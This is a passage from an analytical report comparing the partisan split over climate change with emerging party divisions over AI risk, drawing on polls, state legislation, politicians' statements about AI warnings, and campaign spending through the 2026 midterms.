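Skuce (2015) objected in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the news story misrepresented geoengineering by presenting it as certain to work and promising that it would "spare consumers and businesses from the heavy economic costs" of regulation. But the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne, and reflecting sunlight would need international regulation. The story about emission limits called for a carbon dioxide level of 175 parts per million, which Skuce thought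 must be a typing error because it would bring back the depths of an ice age.

The experiment compared an impossibly harsh remedy with an impossibly easy one. This is a reasonable way to test whether remedies matter at all, but a poor guide to how people would respond to an honest description of a remedy. Skuce also cites a poll in which people who denied that warming was happening overwhelmingly thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

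Republican politicians have not embraced geoengineering either. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025, both with Republican governors and legislatures, banned releasing substances into the air to alter the weather or sunlight. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American voters' views of reflecting sunlight depended more on whether the information came from their own party than on how it described the technology. A remedy that suits conservative values may therefore lose its appeal to conservatives if their party opposes it.

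### How to test the tail-risk argument itself

None of these experiments tested the argument that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify action. The gloomy message in the 63-country study mixed facts with frightening language. Kahan and colleagues' article described catastrophes as the expected result of rising emissions rather than an unlikely one. Participants who rejected either text might have been rejecting its tone, its factual claims or the policies they associated with it.

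A better experiment would give everyone the same central estimate, such as 3 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Half of the participants would read only that. The rest would also read that the warming could be much smaller or much larger, and that the larger figure matters more because damage grows faster as temperatures rise. The average forecast would have to be the same in both versions, or people might be reacting to a forecast of more warming.

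The researchers would then vary the language, so that some people read each version in plain words and others read it with descriptions of burning forests and drowned cities. They would also vary the remedy, with some texts proposing emission limits and others new technology. Two versions of each of the three features would make eight texts, and the researchers could measure each feature's effect separately.

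Researchers would also need to ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much they would pay to reduce the chance of one. Climate surveys often combine these questions. Someone who accepts the tail-risk argument might still think a catastrophe is unlikely but become willing to pay more to prevent it. A survey that asked only about belief in climate change would not detect that effect.

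Another group should read the same argument about something the parties don't fight over, such as a dam that will probably hold but might fail. If neither Democrats nor Republicans followed the reasoning, the problem would be the argument itself. If both followed it for the dam but only Democrats followed it for the climate, the problem would be what climate change has come to mean to Republicans, or how much they trust the scientists who supply the numbers.

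The climate part alone would need about 5,600 Democrats and Republicans to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the parties' reactions. This assumes that support for climate policy has a standard deviation of about 20 points, as it did in the 60-country analysis. With 97 participants, as in Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, the difference would have to be about 23 points for the same chance of detection.

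## Polls on AI risk by party

For several years Republicans worried more about artificial intelligence than Democrats did. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that this gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In most polls from 2026 Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked.

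Pollsters have asked whether AI is dangerous, whether it is developing too fast, whether the government should do more about it, and which party can handle it. These questions are easy to confuse, but someone who fears AI may still oppose slowing it down because China might take the lead, and people who want regulation may trust neither party to write it.

### Whether AI is dangerous

In March 2026, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Including people who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 percent and narrows the gap from 21 points to 11, so the same poll could be reported as showing either division or agreement.

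Concern about AI also covers much more than catastrophe. In the same poll, 78 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so worry about work may explain part of the gap between the parties. In June, Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, asked 1,033 registered voters which of several problems concerned them. Fifty percent of Republicans and 44 percent of Democrats were concerned about humans losing control of powerful AI systems. With about 457 people from each party, that difference could be due to chance, but the poll provides no evidence that Democrats were more worried than Republicans about AI risk itself.

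In September, when warnings from people inside the AI companies filled the news, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But when YouGov asked around the start of June whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed.

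The warnings may have alarmed people over the summer, but the wording probably explains most of this difference. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 1,000 can be concerned that AI might threaten human survival and sensibly call that a real possibility, but the YouGov statement presents the disaster as certain. None of these questions measured how probable people think it is, so the answers can't show whether people accept a tail-risk argument.

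The widest party gap over AI's danger also comes from a September poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question, too, did not specify which risks.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a late September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

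The gap was 5 points in the first poll and about 25 in the second, but differences between the polls may explain part of this apparent growth over the summer. YouGov interviews people who have volunteered for its panel, while AP-NORC uses AmeriSpeak, the random-sample panel from Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment. About 12 percent of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three speeds offered, compared with about 1 percent of AP-NORC's. YouGov's own figure for the whole public was 71 percent on a similar question in early May and 65 percent three weeks later, so a small change in wording or ordinary sampling error can move these numbers by several points. The fall of about 16 points among Republicans is larger than that, and some of it may well be real, but two polls by different organisations can't show how much.

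Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce the danger. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead. AP-NORC's results were similar. Most people in both parties thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. The parties may therefore disagree about the pace of AI partly because they disagree about what would be lost by slowing down.

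Few Americans seem to want AI companies to keep developing AI at their current pace. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

### Whether the government should act

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans, a gap of 29 points, thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Another 23 percent of Republicans thought the government was doing enough, and 18 percent had no opinion.

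By September, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A majority that large limits how divided the parties can be. If Republicans make up 30 percent of adults, more than half of them must have supported the standards, even if everyone who didn't was a Republican. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked people to choose between safety and innovation as a priority for AI. Most Democrats (80 percent) and Republicans (73 percent) chose safety. That was an easy choice to make in a survey, though, because the question didn't mention China or the economy.

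Democrats are now less confident than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024, though this is a separate question from whether they want regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans between 2024 and February 2026, and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats.

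The obvious explanation is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. People were probably judging whoever was in charge, and some may have answered simply to express their opinion of the president. But Pew also asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop AI responsibly. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or none. By 2026 the figures were 53 and 65 percent. The change of president doesn't directly explain this gap, unless Democrats have come to associate the companies with Trump.

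### The same question asked more than once

A poll that repeats its wording is much better evidence of a trend. The best-designed one, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ended before September. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 93 percent of the first group took part both times. Each cell in the table gives the earlier percentage, then the later one.

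| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77, 80 | 53, 58 | 24, 22 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45, 41 | 38, 36 | 7, 5 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57, 69 | 39, 54 | 18, 15 |

Opposition to data centres rose sharply in both parties within four months, but the gap between them hardly changed, so opinion shifted without becoming more partisan. The small changes in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

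YouGov has asked about extinction over a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap between the two groups therefore changed by 20 points. The margin of error on that change would be about 11 points even if each survey had included only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives. This change is the strongest evidence that Americans have begun to divide over AI risk, but the poll compares ideological groups, and the gap between parties may be smaller.

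Two polls taken three years apart also don't show how opinion changed in between. YouGov (2023) found 46 percent of 20,810 adults concerned in April 2023, and the share was 43 percent that November. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36 percent were concerned about the same possibility. Conservatives may therefore have become less worried and then more worried again, and it is impossible to say whether the gap opened before September 2026 or during it.

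Only one set of figures by party covers the periods before, during and after September, and it measures general opinion of AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 38 percent unfavourably in December 2025. The figures were 47 and 48 percent in September, and 54 and 39 percent by early October. Net favourability among Republicans therefore rose 16 points from September to October. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error on that change would be about 13 points.

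Republicans' opinion of AI seems to have worsened in September and recovered within weeks, by which time Trump had come out against a slowdown. They may have been following him, or the alarm may have faded from the news. The public's overall opinion of AI also improved, by a net 10 points.

### Which party people trust

Issue ownership is the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on a given issue. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026 and found that they trusted neither party to handle AI well (The Washington Times, 2026). Later polls differ on which party is ahead. The table includes a Fox News poll from April, a New York Times/Siena poll described in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), and one in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

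| Poll in 2026 | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51 | 46 | 3 |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| Navigator Research, October | 32 | 23 | 44 |

The last column varies from 3 to 44 percent, mostly because some pollsters make it easier than others to avoid choosing a party. Many people avoid choosing when it is easy to do so, but in Navigator's poll only 20 percent did on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy.

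The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in Quinnipiac's poll is weak evidence of an advantage specific to AI, because the same voters preferred a Democratic House of Representatives by 12 points. In the New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, though their lead was well within the margin of error. Neither party has an established advantage on the issue yet. In AP-NORC's poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither.

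Republicans also had no settled view of their own president's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI and 42 percent were not sure. Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved of his handling of AI and 10 percent were not sure. If people mainly copied their own side's leaders, Republicans should have been the first to change their views. In YouGov's figures, liberals changed theirs instead, which looks more like the reaction against the other party that Merkley and Stecula described on climate, with the parties reversed. Liberals might equally have been responding to AI itself, which became far more capable over those three years.

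### Worldview and knowledge

Political outlook explained about a third of the variation in Americans' concern about climate change, but it seems to matter much less for AI, at least in surveys from 2025. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, asked Americans about 16 possible worries about AI, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. A statistical model that included both political alignment and demographic differences explained 8 percent of the variation.

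Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was higher among people who saw AI as risky and people who knew more about it. Left-right ideology made no clear difference to that support or to whether people preferred safety to innovation. But only 2,012 respondents were American, and averaging over seven countries could hide a division that exists mainly in one, as it would have hidden much of the American division over climate.

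Neither study used Kahan's worldview scales, so they test his theory only loosely. The theory suggests that egalitarians would distrust a technology that large companies control, and that individualists would resist warnings that invite restrictions on commerce. But liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023. Their values can't have changed much by 2026, so something else must have made liberals more worried. A defender of the theory could reply, as with climate, that AI acquired a cultural meaning in those years.

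People who say they know more about AI tend to worry about it more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Democrats reported more knowledge than Republicans, but not by enough to explain most of that difference. In the late-2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

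Surveys conflict on how using AI, as distinct from knowing about it, relates to concern. An earlier YouGov survey on nine possible causes of human extinction found that 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 percent of non-users. Perhaps heavy users find AI both more useful and more powerful than others do, so they expect good results in general but take the worst case more seriously. This is a guess, since the two surveys also differ in date and wording.

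These results do not show whether the partisan gap on AI risk widens with knowledge, as the gap on climate did with science comprehension. The published figures break down answers by party and by knowledge, but not by both together. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, a weakness these polls share with Hamilton's climate surveys.

### Compared with climate in the late 1990s

In 1997, Gallup found partisan gaps of 4 to 11 points on global warming, and most of the 2026 gaps on AI are wider. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found a 21-point partisan gap in the share of people very concerned about AI, which is closer to the 22-point gap in 2001 in the share who worried a great deal about global warming.

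The comparison is rough, since being very concerned about AI could mean being concerned about jobs, privacy or schools. The June survey found no clear party gap on losing control of AI, which is closer to the catastrophe that the warnings describe.

Most of the change in opinion on AI risk has been on the left, as it was on climate between 2001 and 2008, but opinion on AI has shifted faster. YouGov's gap between liberals and conservatives moved by 20 points in about three years, while Gallup's partisan gap on whether warming had begun grew by 8 points in the four years after 1997.

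## How politicians, companies and legislatures have lined up on AI risk

American voters divided over climate change after their party leaders did. National leaders of the two parties openly took opposing sides on AI risk in September 2026, within about a week of a series of warnings from inside the AI companies. But several prominent Republicans disagree with President Trump about the danger, and the AI companies' role differs from the oil industry's in the climate debate.

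### What divided state legislators

State legislatures were passing AI laws well before Congress paid much attention. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied when those laws caused fights between the parties. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey, and 129 legislators from 44 states, about 2 percent of those invited, took it. The table gives some of the results in percentages.

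| Legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70 | 61 |
| Saw more risk than benefit in self-driving vehicles | 28 | 31 |
| Preferred formal government regulation of AI | 67 | 38 |
| Saw more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51 | 18 |
| Saw more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

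The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a difference between them is about 18 points. The gaps in the last three rows are too large to be just sampling error, but the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 points in the other rows. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

Jacobson and colleagues also examined the debates over four laws and identified four triggers of partisan conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

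In Idaho, how supporters defined the problem mattered most. A 2019 bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was speculative or nonexistent. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed the software's secrecy instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept one that opened its workings to the public, and passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business if courts release more defendants without bail, had helped write the bill.

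In Illinois, the choice of policy tool affected Republican support for regulating AI in hiring. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report the applicants' race to the state. It included no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators called the reporting an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

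In 2021 Colorado considered a bill requiring insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. In the survey, Republicans gave private companies' advice on AI much more weight than Democrats did, so this combination of witnesses was likely to split the two parties.

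A year later, Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools. The parties often disagree about policing, but this bill also fell under education policy, and some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics also supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, so the policy area may not explain the Republican support. The Illinois amendment likewise introduced both a new tool and the subject of race. Four laws are too few to separate these influences, and the study left out bills that failed, some perhaps because of partisan conflict.

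None of the four laws concerned a catastrophe. On this account, agreement on AI risk should have been easier because the problem was new and neither party was known for it. However, people who take the risk seriously often want the government to have the power to block a model's release, a much stronger tool than disclosure. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a weak law to prevent a stronger one and Democrats accept it as a first step.

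### From a near-unanimous vote to the September warnings

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Trump's tax and spending bill that was meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The vote showed that Republicans would not automatically support the AI industry. It was weaker evidence that they feared AI, since a senator could also have voted this way to protect children online, musicians' rights or the powers of the states. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. In July 1997 the Senate had been just as united against a treaty like Kyoto, but within three months the parties were quarrelling in public about the climate.

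In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of both companies also spoke out. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Associated Press's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed.

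Trump responded the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins".

On Monday he went further in a series of posts on Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the fear "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia "or the Global Warming Scam". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the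 Hoax Buster*).

These posts were a very clear elite cue. A Republican who had never thought about AI risk learned from them that it belonged with global warming and that Democrats were behind it.

Trump's argument about China is separate from his claim that the danger is a hoax. Someone could believe that AI might kill everyone and still want the United States to build it first, hoping that Americans would handle it more safely. But that argument depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Later that month, while visiting Washington, Xi spoke of the need to prevent AI's misuse and said it "must be kept under human control", according to the opinion column *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026). Seventeen Democratic senators had asked Trump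 to use the meeting to seek an agreement on slowing development, but he did not. Xi's words don't show that China would have accepted such an agreement, though the United States could find out only by asking.

### What Democrats proposed

In the week before Trump's posts, Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI. At an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, he said he would tell voters, "Here's our plan for safety". He also wanted Democrats to talk about protecting children and where AI might destroy jobs. Jeffries then called for the country to "slow down the pace of development" to avoid a possible catastrophe.

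Democrats agreed more on the urgency of AI risk than on what to do about it. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes proposals that ranged from creating a special Senate committee with the power to demand evidence to banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban. They would also pause advanced AI development, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

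Leubsdorf argues that Democrats became AI's strongest critics as Trump became known as its supporter. That would fit the shift among liberals in YouGov's polls, although Democrats were also reacting to the alarming news. Voters heard Jeffries and Trump within days of each other, so it will be hard to tell which of them Republican voters were responding to, as it was with climate in 2009.

### Republicans who want limits on AI

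On the day of Trump's posts, reporters asked John Thune of South Dakota, then the Senate majority leader, whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He said it posed "some potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me". He also wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always talk about the worst case. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks under federal oversight.

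Negotiators considered giving companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and letting the commerce secretary demand proof that they had met it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, a step the Senate had refused to take the year before. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, told Everett and Gold that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

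Other Republicans went further than Thune. Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk". He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on a federal programme to test and monitor AI systems, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed requiring companies to build in a "kill switch" that a human could use. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally and former White House strategist, joined Sanders in calling for more oversight (Hale 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

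Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and another Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up.

Unexpected messengers like these persuaded some Republicans in climate experiments, but neither Rogers nor Hawley had as much to lose as Bob Inglis did in 2010. Rogers was running in a swing state when large majorities wanted AI companies to meet safety standards, so he may have gained more votes than he lost by disagreeing with Trump. Hawley has criticised big technology companies for years. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence of danger than Inglis's, but they may still show other Republicans that worrying about AI is compatible with supporting Trump.

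### Companies that warn about their own products

Oil companies publicly cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had described. Several leading AI companies have instead told the public that their products could be catastrophic and asked the government for rules. This makes it harder to accuse the AI industry of hiding what it knows, but it lets opponents of regulation argue that the companies are exaggerating the danger for their own benefit.

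Trump's allies in Silicon Valley argue that the dominant companies want regulations that would protect them from competitors. Regulation can have this effect because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If mandatory testing cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 percent of it on testing, while one with $100 million would spend half. JD Vance, now vice president, warned as a senator that premature regulation could shield established companies in this way (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

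The strength of the charge depends on the rule. Thune and Klobuchar's bill would apply to developers of the most advanced models, so it would spare most small companies but might hurt those trying to catch up with the leaders. A general slowdown could also cost the leaders a great deal. Trump made this point when he asked why the heads of an industry would call for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but the risk of such losses is also a reason to think the industry's heads may be sincere. His objection is hard to reconcile with his allies' claim that the companies expect to profit from regulation.

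David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely think AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the same argument. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and the danger remains if the rivals carry on. A company can therefore sincerely want limits on the whole industry and still keep developing AI at full speed until those limits exist. Still, a company that gave up revenue by slowing down would provide stronger evidence of its sincerity than one that only issued a warning.

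Sacks also said the alarm came from a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included officials from the Biden administration. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election. These accusations resemble the claim that climate scientists exaggerate to win grants or help Democrats, and they give Republicans a reason to discount a warning without examining it.

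The charge of self-interest is weaker against people like Coxon, who gave up a job at the company he criticised. Former employees may have other motives, such as wanting attention, but they are unlikely to be trying to protect Anthropic's market share.

Johnson was less dismissive than Trump. He rejected an emergency moratorium and told Congress not to "smother American innovation", but conceded that "we may need to do something". He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies.

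Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, the Trump administration announced an agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies committed to safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. Franzen reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated draft language. The accord left room for later legislation but created no regulator. A Republican voter could take the accord as a sign that the danger is real, or that the companies already have it under control.

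### Campaign money on both sides

The industry also divided over the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slowdown while its president was funding opponents of strict regulation.

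Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Both networks have a Democratic arm and a Republican arm, so neither campaigned for only one party. Together they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't suggest that Democratic voters rejected AI safety.

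The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million in South Carolina to support the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

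In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million of his own money to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon after trying to restrict the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If voters come to see one company as Trump's ally and the other as his enemy, they may judge each company's warnings about AI by how they feel about Trump.

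### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen in the House. Rogers was among the Republicans who lost. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, interprets the result as a vote against the technology industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local contests. The September polls support Hashim's view, because in one of them the Democrats led on AI by about as much as they led overall. Voters did oppose data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use without fearing extinction from AI.

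Hashim also writes that groups favouring AI safety "won big". Stan cites a count of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either network lost. The election went so heavily to one party that a candidate's party probably mattered much more than which AI group paid for the advertisements.

By early December the election had changed what Congress was likely to discuss, but it had not changed the law because the new members take office in January. Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm and the effect of data centres on electricity bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). They also want AI executives to testify under oath.

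Trump can veto any of these bills. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if everyone voted. Hashim still expects a strong AI law early in 2027, because the defeat may make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump and discourage AI companies from fighting Congress. Haven is less hopeful and expects the industry to use its money and access to win over Democrats.

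Democrats will run the hearings from January, so the news will probably show more Democrats warning about AI, as it did with climate after they won Congress in 2006. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, Republican voters should become more sceptical of AI risk, even if Thune and Hawley don't change their positions.

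## Proposals for keeping AI risk out of party conflict

The AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors who want to reduce AI risk, has drawn lessons from climate politics for years. Most of its proposals date from before Trump called the danger a hoax. Researchers have tested some of them on the issue of AI, but nobody has shown that any would keep Democrats and Republicans from dividing over it.

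| Proposal | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|
| Keep allies in both parties | No, inferred from the history of environmentalism |
| Take no position on unrelated causes | No, inferred from the history of environmentalism |
| Use speakers each side trusts | Partly, in focus groups |
| Offer remedies that don't all require a larger state | Partly, in focus groups and a survey |
| Speak of concrete harms before extinction | Yes, but not for its effect on the partisan gap |
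| Build institutions before the issue becomes prominent | No, inferred from climate legislation |

### Allies in both parties

Jeffrey Heninger's report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, makes the fullest case for seeking support from both parties. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a short summary, attributes the partisan split over environmentalism to individual decisions more than ideology. Climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Flawed legislation then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans.

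One of Heninger's examples is the energy tax that President Clinton proposed in 1993. It exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit very little carbon dioxide. The administration granted exemptions to one industry after another, then gave up on the tax.

Heninger compares the split with other cases to argue that it was avoidable. President Reagan wanted a smaller government but supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In seven of the 17 rich countries Pew surveyed in 2021, left and right did not differ significantly in their willingness to change how they live to limit warming. The seven included France and South Korea, even though their politics are generally very partisan.

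These comparisons don't show that environmentalists could have prevented the American split. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* objects that Heninger gives little evidence of what the movement did in those years and doesn't say what it should have done instead. To the reviewer, the report seems to assume that environmentalists could have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore. The reviewer's own theory is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were bound to clash once policies threatened the companies' profits, and that both were powerful enough to find a party to represent them.

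The voting record in Congress partly supports the reviewer, since House Democrats and Republicans were already 17 points apart on environmental votes in 1980. But Britain had oil and coal companies too, and its main parties agreed on climate for most of two decades. Heninger is probably right that the split was avoidable, but it is much less clear that activists could have prevented it.

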